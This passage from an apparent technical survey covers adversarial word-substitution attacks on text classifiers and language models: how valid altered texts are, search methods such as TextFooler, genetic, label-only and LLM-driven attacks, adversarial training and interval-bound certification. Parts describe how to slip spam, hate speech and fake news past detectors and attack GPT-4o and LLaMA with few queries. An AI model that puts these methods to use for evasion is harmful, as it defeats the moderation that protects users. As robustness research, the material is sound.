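Synonym lists, paraphrase generators and inserted sentences can all produce texts whose correct answer has changed, and a search for the worst case tends to find those texts. If 1% of the rewrites of a positive review have become negative, a flawless classifier will label them negative, and each one will count as a successful attack. The successful attacks therefore probably contain a larger share of invalid texts than the full set does, so both need checking.

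### Step 1: Choose the requirements that the attacker must meet

Morris and colleagues separate four requirements and illustrate them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Requirement | What it rules out | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A different message | "a winter's day" |
| Grammar | New grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
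| Overlap | Too many changed characters or words | "conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day" |
| No suspicion | Signs that someone altered the text | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Chiang and Lee require a synonym swap to meet all four conditions, but many attackers need fewer. Someone who disguises a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar. Someone who shares a pirated PDF or streams a pirated boxing match doesn't need to avoid suspicion. Fake news has to mislead readers as well as pass a detector. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, mention an altered fake story that escaped detection by using invented names such as "Donald Hobo", which would convince few readers.

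### Step 2: Ask about the label separately from the meaning

As the swap of "why" for "wherefore" showed, a change can keep the meaning and still alter the label. Jin and colleagues give another example, from a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" does not, since the kid may be a boy. A change can also alter the meaning and keep the label, as when "the pizza was great" becomes "the pasta was great" in a sentiment task.

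For training or certifying a classifier, preserving the label matters most, because the robust loss pairs every altered text with the original's label. Preserving the meaning also matters when the attacker has a message to get across. To check the label, people who haven't seen the original should do the classification task on the altered text.

Word changes are more likely to alter the correct label in tasks that depend on exact wording. When people labelled both the original and the TextFooler version of a text, the two labels agreed for 92% of film-review sentences but only 85% of sentence pairs. Fact-checking may be worse still. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that one word-replacement attack kept the meaning of 7% of the texts, changed it in 63% and turned 30% into nonsense, although automatic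 scores had suggested much better quality.

### Step 3: Read the candidate words

Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 altered news stories with which PWWS, the attack based on WordNet, had fooled a BERT topic classifier. They used software to identify the sense of each original word in its sentence and checked whether the replacement was a synonym in that sense. Only 20.2% of the 26,600 replacements were, while 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense and 3.8% were other forms of the original word.

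They also drew up lists of 30 candidates for words that TextFooler had replaced. On average, the lists contained:

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

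These counts probably overstate the problem. The software makes mistakes, and a good substitute that WordNet doesn't list counts as "anything else". Chiang and Lee found mostly unrelated words in that column, but they didn't ask other people to rate them. Still, even if there were ten times as many good candidates, a list of 30 would contain only about two. A designer can quickly estimate how many good candidates the lists contain by reading them for a few dozen words in their sentences.

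### Step 4: Test each filter on changes known to be bad

Most candidates are bad, so the quality of the set depends on the filters. Chiang and Lee measured how well similarity between counter-fitted word vectors separates synonyms that match the word's intended sense from other replacements. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Kind of bad replacement | Score |
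|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other form of the same word | 0.433 |

Filtering by word similarity removes antonyms and unrelated words, but it does little to catch substitutes that match the wrong sense of the original word. Other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", also score higher than true synonyms, so a stricter threshold favours ungrammatical swaps.

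Sentence similarity is a less useful check. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per news story with random common words and compared the passages around the changes using the sentence encoder from TextFooler. The average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks usually set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. A threshold of 0.85 might reject a story with ten random words, but antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, so no threshold can separate them.

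A similarity filter should also compare each version with the original text, but TextFooler's code compares it with the previous version. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) corrected this in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* without changing the thresholds. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news stories and from 90% to 49% on short business reviews.

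Grammar checkers miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool, a rule-based checker, had found no mistakes, and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that LanguageTool reported errors in 17.7% of altered texts, while people said that 40.6% contained errors that the originals didn't.

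Removing one filter at a time shows how much each limits the attack. The version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues tightened to match human judgement fooled BERT on 5.3% of Yelp reviews. The figure rose to 74.6% without the word-similarity threshold, 22.9% without the sentence-similarity threshold and 5.8% without the grammar checker. The word-similarity threshold therefore limits the attack most. It favours other forms of the same word, which probably explains why the strict attack produced changes like "film" to "films".

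Another option is to use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and accept a rewrite only if it follows from the original and the original follows from it. *D-Judge* (2026) compared this two-way test with a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8 on 100 rewritten chatbot answers. The two-way test matched people's judgements better, but agreed with them only 73% of the time. About 90% of the rewrites it accepted were good, but it rejected 28% of all the good rewrites.

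### Step 5: Ask people, and include unaltered texts

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about texts from nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each person first saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, with no text appearing in both versions. They labelled each text's sentiment, rated its clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They saw altered texts beside their originals only in the last part of the survey, where they judged whether the changes had kept the meaning.

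People gave the correct label to 71.9% of altered texts and 88.8% of originals. The 28% error rate on altered texts therefore overstates the damage, because people disagreed with the official label on 11% of texts that nobody had touched. To estimate the share $v$ of altered texts that kept their label, suppose that people label a text whose sentiment has flipped as accurately as any other text. They would then give it the old label 11.2% of the time, so

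$$0.719 = 0.888\,v + 0.112\,(1-v)$$

which gives $v \approx 0.78$. About 22% of the altered texts would have lost their label. If those texts instead became so unclear that people guessed, 0.5 replaces 0.112, and the share that lost its label rises to about 44%. The survey can't tell these cases apart, but both estimates are above the 17 points that simple subtraction gives.

The average also hides large differences between attacks. These are six of the nine:

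| Texts | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning kept, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of the 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |

The faster attack uses the fixed lists and language-model filter of Jia and colleagues. Of the attacks compared, it kept the meaning best and raised the least suspicion, which is some reassurance about proofs that cover similar lists. The comparison favours it a little, because it can change at most 20% of the words, while the sample included texts from other attacks that changed up to 40%. People found heavily altered texts more suspicious and less faithful to the original, but the number of changes didn't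 affect how often they gave the correct label.

With BAE and CLARE, people's labels were little better than chance. Both attacks hide the original word from the model that proposes candidates, which probably explains the low scores. All the texts were English sentiment examples of at most 50 words, and the attacks may do less damage to longer texts.

Tests of whether people can spot altered text should also measure how often they suspect unaltered text. When Morris and colleagues mixed real film-review sentences with versions altered by TextFooler, people suspected 57% of the altered sentences and 19% of the real ones.

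### Step 6: Ask whether the change keeps the meaning

Four studies asked people how well TextFooler's altered texts kept the original meaning and got very different answers. The last column gives their averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | Question | Average | From 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Is the sentence similar, ambiguous or dissimilar? | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues | Do the changes preserve the original meaning? | 3.28 of 5 | 0.57 |
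| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Does the altered text preserve the meaning? | 2.47 of 4 | 0.49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Does this highlighted change preserve the meaning? | 3.47 of 7 | 0.41 |

The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap. Two sentences that share most of their words look similar even if they mean different things, and a reader comparing two long texts may not look closely at the few words that differ. Morris and colleagues therefore highlighted the changed characters, and Hauser and colleagues showed only a window of 11 words around each change. The studies also differ in the number of judges per text (Jin and colleagues used two), the attacked models and the datasets. An experiment that changed only the question would show how much its wording matters.

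Morris and colleagues had ten crowdworkers rate whether the meaning survived in each of 100 successful attacks per method and dataset, and required an average rating of at least 4, meaning "agree". Neither attack they tested came close; the 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues, for example, scored 2.70. They then chose the thresholds at which people on average agreed that the meaning survived, 0.90 for word similarity and 0.98 for sentence similarity. Together with the grammar check, these thresholds raised the ratings to between 3.94 and 4.18 but cut the success rate from over 80% to under 20%. The sentence threshold is specific to the encoder they used, a version of BERT trained to compare sentences. Hauser and colleagues object that such strict thresholds exclude many changes that people accept, so the lower success rates may understate the model's weakness.

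Workers' judgments also depend on the instructions and test questions. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers added a note explaining the difference between fitting the same sentences and having the same meaning. They also included pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", to reject careless workers.

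Their final result is the harshest in the literature. They counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was at least 5 of 7, meaning "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements passed. Most attacks change several words, so they estimated the share of attacks in which every replacement is valid as

$$\sum_i p(i)\, s^i$$

where $p(i)$ is the probability that an attack changes $i$ words and $s$ is the share of valid replacements. With $s = 0.24$, an attack that changes two words is valid 6% of the time, and one that changes three words 1.4%. The estimate came to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so 96% to 99% of the successful attacks didn't preserve the meaning.

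The formula assumes that each replacement is valid or invalid independently of the others. If good replacements cluster in certain texts, the true share of valid attacks is higher than the formula gives. Hauser and colleagues think it is lower, because readers become less tolerant as changes accumulate.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 86% of TextFooler's texts kept the correct label. This is compatible with the result above because the two studies measure different things. A film review can contain several poor word choices and still be clearly negative. The 86% is more relevant to a sentiment classifier, and the 4% to an attacker who has to convey an exact message.

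### Step 7: Validate a language model before using it as a judge

Human ratings are too slow for sets with millions of members, so researchers in 2025 and 2026 often ask a language model whether a change kept the meaning or the label. This judge should be a different model from the one that wrote the changes. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates rewrites, also reports how much the text changed, because a judge can easily approve rewrites that barely differ from the originals.

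The judge's instructions should cover both meaning and label. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the judge must check separately that each question entails the other and that both have the same correct answer. The judge can also label the altered text without seeing the original. In *LBA*, GPT-4o gave the correct label to 66.2% of altered film-review sentences and 91.5% of the originals. Ten volunteers labelled only 70.4% correctly in a similar test, so the attack probably changed many of the labels and didn't just fool GPT-4o. On longer IMDB reviews, GPT-4o labelled 91.9% of the altered texts correctly, close to its 93.3% on the originals.

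Before comparing an LLM judge with people, a study should check that the judge gives consistent answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) repeated identical prompts to measure random variation, then reworded them to measure how much further agreement fell. One judge gave a different answer to the identical prompt more than a fifth of the time. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found low agreement between differently worded versions of a judge's instructions, although human annotators had checked that the versions meant the same. Because wording affects both LLM and human judges, a study should settle on its judge prompt before collecting results.

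The next step is to have people label a sample of the pairs the judge has ruled on. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) is a good example, although its judge compared requests to edit a text. An annotator who could not see the judge's verdicts labeled 50 pairs that it had accepted and 50 that it had rejected, and agreed with it on 93 of the 100. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.86, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.96.

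Balancing the sample ensures that it contains rejected pairs, but the results must then be reweighted by the judge's actual acceptance rate. Suppose that the judge accepts 90% of all pairs, and that 47 of the 50 sampled acceptances and 46 of the 50 sampled rejections were right. Then 5.4% of all pairs are bad ones that the judge accepted, and 9.2% are bad ones that it rejected. The judge catches only 63% of the bad pairs, even though it was right on 93% of the sample.

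Raw agreement can mislead even more without balancing. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports 94% agreement between people and a judge on whether altered prompts kept their meaning. A judge that accepted every prompt would do as well if 94% of the prompts had kept their meaning. When people and GPT-4o rated the quality of paraphrases from 1 to 5, the rank correlation between their scores was only 0.447.

The labelled sample should also resemble the texts the judge will assess. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) validated a small model on a benchmark of 1,379 ordinary sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. TextFooler's sentence encoder had scored well on the same benchmark, yet it couldn't separate antonyms from synonyms.

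*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) used a harder test, in which two language models judged 529 edits that crowdworkers had made to reviews to change their sentiment about food or service. Other workers had labelled the results, and the test included all 89 edits that had failed to make the intended change. The models rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct. They also rejected half of the correct edits, though some of those had other flaws that the human labels didn't cover. When the researchers planted minor factual changes, the models accepted between 52% and 88% of them.

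With human labels, one can correct the judge's overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same reasoning as the estimate of $v$ in Step 5. If $\hat p$ is the share of texts that the judge accepts, $q_1$ the share of valid texts that it accepts, and $q_0$ the share of invalid texts that it rejects, the share that is really valid is approximately

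$$\hat v = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a judge accepts 90% of valid texts ($q_1 = 0.9$), rejects 70% of invalid ones ($q_0 = 0.7$), and accepts 78% of the altered texts, then an estimated 80% of the altered texts are valid. When $q_1$ and $q_0$ are measured on 100 valid and 100 invalid texts labeled by humans, this estimate is uncertain by roughly 9 points either way, however many texts the judge rates.

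The denominator, known as Youden's J, indicates whether the correction is worth making. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that errors in the calibration grow in proportion to 1/J. The two judges of edited reviews have a J of only $0.84 + 0.50 - 1 = 0.34$, so any such error would roughly triple.

Fiedler also warns against reusing a calibration. Lee and colleagues showed that a calibration carries over to new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether an item is correct, but that condition often fails. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, its J was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for those from another, and sharing a calibration between models can reverse which one looks better. Different attacks probably cause the same problem, since a judge may easily spot a random word but miss a synonym in the wrong sense. Each attack therefore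 needs its own labelled sample, drawn from its final outputs. This matters most if the judge also filters texts during the attack, because the search will then keep the invalid texts that the judge accepts.

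## Searching the set for the worst case and training on it

On images, attackers find bad cases by gradient ascent. They repeatedly shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and every step gives another image. With text, a small step away from a word's vector almost always gives a vector that belongs to no word, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words fills only 50,000 points in a space of several hundred dimensions. Rounding to the nearest word rarely helps. After a small step the nearest word is usually still the original, and after a large step the gradient no longer predicts the loss well. Text attackers therefore swap whole words, and their searches differ in which swaps they try and whether they ever undo one.

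### Greedy search: TextFooler

TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, needs only the model's scores:

1. Delete each word $i$ in turn and measure how far the correct class's score falls: $I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$. If the deletion changes the prediction to another class, add the rise in that class's score.
2. Sort the words by $I_i$ and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
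3. Take the highest-ranked word and put each of its permitted substitutes into the text, one at a time.
4. If any substitute changes the prediction, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the correct class's score the most, provided that one lowers it at all, and move to the next word.

The search fails if it runs out of words to swap. It never revisits a swap, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The search reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6%, using an average of 1,134 queries per review and changing an average of 6.1% of the words.

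Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing the same share of words in random order. BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences then fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the ranked attack. But in *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) let the search continue through every word, and random order succeeded on 17.6% of such sentences, compared with 17.0% for deletion ranking. The ranking probably matters most when the attacker can change only a few words.

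### Evolving a population of sentences

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues also uses the model's scores, but it works on 60 altered copies of the text at once. It creates each copy by choosing a random word, favouring words with many neighbours, and replacing it with the permitted substitute that most raises the score of the wrong class. If the model still classifies every copy correctly, the attack produces a new generation. It keeps the best copy unchanged and draws pairs of parents at random, favouring copies with a higher score for the wrong class. Each child takes every word at random from one parent or the other and then receives one more swap. The attack runs for at most 20 generations.

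Breeding can combine useful swaps from different copies. Greedily applying the same kind of swap to one copy fooled the film-review classifier on 52% of reviews and changed 19% of the words, while the full attack fooled it on 97% and changed 14.7% of the words. A successful attack on a review took 43.5 seconds on average on one graphics processor.

### Swapping along the gradient

An attacker who can see inside the model can use the gradient to rank whole-word swaps. If $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the vectors of the current word and its substitute, HotFlip's estimate for characters becomes

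$$\Delta L \approx (v_b - v_a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_a}$$

For several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each one and add up the estimates.

The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly between two words, so it can be wrong when they are far apart. *White-to-Black* (2019) therefore introduces HotFlip+, which uses the estimate to discard weak candidates and then runs the model on the rest. *TextGrad* (2022) adapts the repeated gradient steps of image attacks to text.

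A gradient-guided search can find only attacks that the set contains. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed one or two word swaps, and required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and a word vector whose cosine similarity to the original's was above 0.8. Under these constraints, they fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

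### How a greedy search misses a successful attack

Take the invented sentence "A clever film with a quiet ending", which is positive. Suppose that "clever" may become "smart" or "ingenious", and "quiet" may become "subdued". A classifier gives the six possible versions these invented probabilities of being positive:

| | quiet | subdued |
|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| smart | 0.63 | 0.61 |
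| ingenious | 0.78 | 0.37 |

A greedy search first changes "clever" to "smart", because 0.63 is the lowest score that one swap can reach. Adding "subdued" lowers the score only to 0.61, and no words are left to change, so the search reports that the attack failed. But the classifier gives "An ingenious film with a subdued ending" a score of 0.37 and labels it negative. The greedy search misses this sentence because neither swap is enough alone, and it discards "ingenious" before it tries "subdued".

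Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several partly altered texts at each step. If it kept two texts, it would retain both "smart" and "ingenious" and find the successful pair. Best-first search keeps every text it has scored and returns to the most promising unexplored one when a path stops improving. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) applies it to synonym swaps. To save queries, the search first masks each word to choose a position, then tries that position's substitutes.

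Yoo and colleagues measured how often such misses happen by running different searches on identical perturbation sets. These are their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with no limit on queries:

| Search | Success, counter-fitted neighbours | Queries | Success, WordNet synonyms | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion, then greedy | 33.7% | 189 | 54.3% | 238 |
| Ranked by gradient, then greedy | 33.2% | 55 | 53.7% | 94 |
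| Greedy over all swaps | 39.5% | 810 | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Beam search with 8 texts | 42.7% | 5,546 | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Genetic | 37.6% | 5,098 | 62.1% | 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 74.9% | 28,971 |

Particle swarm search also evolves a population, but it mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best text overall. On counter-fitted neighbours, it broke 47.2% of the reviews, so TextFooler's kind of search must have missed successful attacks on at least 13.5% of them. On short film-review sentences, beam search, the genetic attack and particle swarm each succeeded 21.8% of the time, which suggests they found nearly every successful attack in those smaller sets.

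A failed attack proves nothing about the texts in the set that it didn't try. A new attack's higher success rate doesn't show that it searches better if it also searches a larger set. TextFooler's success rate on IMDB was 99.7%, against 97.0% for the genetic attack, but the two used different filters. When Yoo and colleagues ran both searches on the same set, the genetic attack did better than TextFooler's ranking on Yelp but needed about 27 times as many queries.

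### Training on random swaps and on attack results

The simplest way to train on the set is to add random members of it to the training data. A random member is unlikely to be close to the worst one when the text is long. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021), random augmentation trailed the convex-hull method described below by 46.0 points under the genetic attack on IMDB reviews, but by only 7.8 points on pairs of short sentences.

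Adding successful attacks to the training data concentrates training on harder texts. Researchers usually attack a trained model once and retrain on the results, and the benefits are modest. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 attacked reviews and retrained from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of those 1,000 correctly but was no more robust on the test set. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on film-review sentences, and from 4.0% to 8.3% on sentence pairs.

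These attacked texts exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the retrained model has different ones. Ivgi and Berant therefore generate new attacks at every training step, and half of each batch is texts that fool, or nearly fool, the current model. This improved robustness substantially on three datasets but made training far slower. They also found that adding four to eight random variants of each example, without running any attack, worked as well as or better than adding attacked texts once, and was about ten times faster. Random augmentation may have looked better here than in other studies because Ivgi and Berant used large pretrained models and a stricter synonym filter.

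Training on fresh attacks requires a cheap search, which is why *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) ranks words by gradient instead of deleting each one. Ebrahimi and colleagues made their training attack cheaper still by computing one gradient and applying all the best character flips at once. The results for their news classifier were:

| Training | Error on clean text | Success rate of HotFlip |
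|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Character changes chosen without the gradient | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's character flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real flips also lowered the error on clean text, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the test attack using beam search when the training attack didn't.

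### Training on the convex hull

Another approach changes the set so that gradient ascent works. For a word $x_i$ with permitted substitutes $s_1, \dots, s_T$, including the word itself, the convex hull is every weighted average of their vectors:

$$\text{conv}\,S(x_i) = \Big\{ \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\, v(s_j) \;:\; w_{ij} \ge 0,\; \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} = 1 \Big\}$$

The adversary may choose any point of the hull at each position. Setting $w_{ij} = e^{u_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{u_{ik}}$ makes the weights positive and sum to 1 for any real $u_{ij}$, so the search can take gradient steps on the $u_{ij}$ without leaving the hull.

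The hull is the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all the substitutes, but nearly all of its points don't correspond to words. If "good" may become "decent" or "great", the hull is a triangle with the embeddings of those three words at its corners. A point halfway between "decent" and "great" doesn't correspond to a word, so an attacker can't type it and a reader can't judge whether it keeps the label.

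Enlarging a set never lowers the robust loss, so training on the hulls is cautious, but it may use the model's capacity on inputs that no text can produce. It also doesn't prove that the model is robust, because gradient ascent may miss the worst point in the hulls just as a greedy search may miss the worst text.

Dong and colleagues' method, ASCC, discourages false points by subtracting a penalty from the adversary's objective. The penalty is the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j w_{ij} \log w_{ij}$, which is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when the weights are equal. On IMDB, adding the penalty raised a convolutional network's clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2% and its accuracy under the greedy attack PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. A penalty that was too strong weakened training because the adversary could no longer find bad enough points.

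Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) introduced DNE in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. It starts from random blending weights, moves them along the gradient and trains on every point along the way. At prediction time, DNE averages its predictions over several random blends of each input word with its neighbours. If an attacker has already replaced the original word, those neighbours may be two steps away from it. Because of this, DNE enlarges the hull during training to include the substitutes' own substitutes. Removing the enlargement cut accuracy under the genetic attack by 45 points.

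Both studies tested recurrent networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The genetic attack in this table uses a language model to reject ill-fitting words:

| Study | Training | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Standard | 89.8% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Random substitutes | 89.7% | 40.5% | 37.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Adversarial examples | 85.6% | 56.6% | 35.4% |
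| Zhou and colleagues | DNE | 88.2% | 80.5% | 82.3% |
| Dong and colleagues | Standard | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Dong and colleagues | Ball around the word vectors | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Dong and colleagues | Substitutes chosen by HotFlip's estimate | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Dong and colleagues | ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

The choice of attack changes the ranking of the weaker defences. Removing the language-model filter from the genetic attack lowered the accuracy of the network trained on random substitutes from 40.5% to 8.1%, but lowered DNE's only from 80.5% to 77.2% and ASCC's from 79.0% to 76.7%. Some of DNE's advantage may come from its random blends, which make the scores noisy and could mislead a search even though successful attacks still exist. Switching off the averaging lowered DNE's accuracy under the unfiltered attack by 9.4 points.

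With BERT, these methods lose more clean accuracy or gain less robustness. ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. On sentence pairs, DNE kept clean accuracy at 89.3%, compared with 90.5% for standard training, and reached 61.6% under the unfiltered attack, compared with 58.2% for ordinary adversarial training.

Hull training seems to work partly by changing the word vectors. A blend depends on the vectors of all the substitutes, so each training step adjusts them together. Dong and colleagues copied the vectors from an ASCC model into a new recurrent network, froze them and trained the rest normally. Its accuracy was 73.4% under the genetic attack and 84.1% on clean text, compared with 7.9% and 88.5% with ordinary GloVe vectors.

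A ball around each word vector, unlike the hull, needs no substitution list. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defences that could not use the attacker's lists. On news articles, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 19.1% after standard training, 24.8% after training against small gradient steps within a ball, and 38.6% after adding attack results to the training data. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 94.7%. The paper's own method, FreeLB++, enlarges the ball and takes more steps, and it beat the best earlier defence by 13.6 points under TextFooler. The weak result for balls in the table above may therefore be due more to their size than to their shape.

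### Attacks with few queries

Services that use language models often return only a label, charge for each query and may detect hundreds of similar inputs. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that needs only labels. It swaps random synonyms into up to 30% of the positions until the label changes. It then restores original words for as long as the label stays changed, starting with those that most increase similarity to the original text. A genetic search improves the result.

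*LBA* (2026) starts the same way but replaces the genetic search with random sampling. It repeatedly changes a word at one of the altered positions. It is more likely to accept a change that keeps the text fluent and similar to the original, and it favours positions that have often appeared in successful attacks. Because it can revisit any altered position, it avoids the trap in the invented example.

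With 50 queries per film-review sentence, the label-only attacks made BERT misclassify the text 90.7% of the time, compared with 13.7% for TextFooler, which uses many of its first queries to rank words. The label-only attacks all have the same success rate because they share the same random start, and their later steps only bring the altered text closer to the original. LBA changed 14.0% of the words, while the next best label-only attack changed 21.6%.

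On larger models with the same budget, LBA succeeded on 89.6% of sentences against LLaMA 2, 96.6% against Vicuna and 71.7% against a small variant of GPT-4o. On longer Yelp reviews, with 200 queries, it succeeded against the GPT-4o variant 50.7% of the time but changed 22.3% of the words. Many of these successes are probably invalid, because GPT-4o and human volunteers often disagreed with the original labels on sentences that LBA had changed less.

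### Attacks written by language models

A language model can also run the search by rewriting a text, reading the result and trying again. The main attack of Sultana and colleagues uses separate model calls to explain why the target classified the text correctly, turn that explanation into instructions, rewrite the text, and score its similarity to the original. The scores and the target's new answer feed into the next attempt, for up to eight rounds. A version that uses less compute gives one model fixed instructions and tells it only whether each attempt made the target misclassify the text and was similar enough to the original.

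| Task | GPT-4o, several calls | GPT-4o, cheaper version | Llama-3-70B, several calls | Llama-3-70B, cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 52% | 25% | 64% | 74% |
| Other spam | 47% | 44% | 61% | 75% |
| Hate speech | 97% | 92% | 99% | 90% |
| Toxic comments | 75% | 75% | 86% | 60% |
| Fake news | 65% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

The unguided changes mentioned earlier succeeded on at most 1.15% of the same inputs, which suggests that feedback matters much more than skill at rewording. When GPT-4o wrote attacks against Llama-3-70B, the success rates were between 48% and 93%. Both targets are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

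Some of the successful rewrites changed the correct label. Sultana and colleagues found that rewritten hate speech was often less aggressive, that spam had lost its links and phone numbers, and that some fake news contained invented scenarios. On Llama-3-70B, the cheaper version produced spam messages that kept only fragments of the originals, yet the similarity checker, which was also Llama, gave them high scores. This probably explains why the cheaper version appeared to do better on spam.

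The attack with several calls cost $0.070 per input on GPT-4o, and the cheaper version cost $0.015. Attacking each of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews once at the higher rate would cost about $1,750, and training on fresh attacks would cost that much again on every pass through the data. Human label checks would add to the cost.

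## Certifying word substitutions with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) provides the proofs for certified accuracy. It computes, layer by layer, lower and upper limits on every activation that hold for every member of the substitution set. If the limits on the final scores guarantee that the correct class scores highest, the model is right on the whole set. Researchers first used IBP on image classifiers, and in 2019 two groups, Jia et al. and Huang et al., independently adapted it to text.

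### From a list of words to limits on the scores

The method begins by replacing each substitution list with a box. If $v(w)_j$ is the $j$-th coordinate of the vector of word $w$, the limits for position $i$ of the text are

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} v(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} v(w)_j$$

This is the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains the vectors of all the permitted words. It also contains their convex hull and usually a lot of empty space. The method then works out what the network could output for any point in the boxes, without using the words themselves.

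An affine layer computes weighted sums, $z = a^\top h + b$. The sum is largest when every positive weight meets an upper limit and every negative weight meets a lower limit. In terms of the midpoints and half-widths of the intervals, this gives

$$\mu = a^\top \frac{\ell + u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a|^\top \frac{u - \ell}{2}$$

and $z$ lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$. An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, is even simpler. If its input lies between $\ell$ and $u$, its output lies between $\sigma(\ell)$ and $\sigma(u)$.

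These two rules cover plain feedforward and convolutional networks. Jia and colleagues added rules for two operations that language models need. One is the product of two activations, which LSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text word by word) use to control how much information to keep. The smallest and largest possible products always occur when each factor is at one of its limits, so the rule only has to check four combinations. If one factor lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and the other between −1 and 2, the four products are −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.8, so the result lies between −0.9 and 1.8.

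The other operation is softmax, which attention layers use to turn scores $z_j$ into weights that add up to 1. The weight on word $c$ is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

$$u^{\text{weight}}_c = \frac{e^{u_c}}{e^{u_c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{\ell_j}}$$

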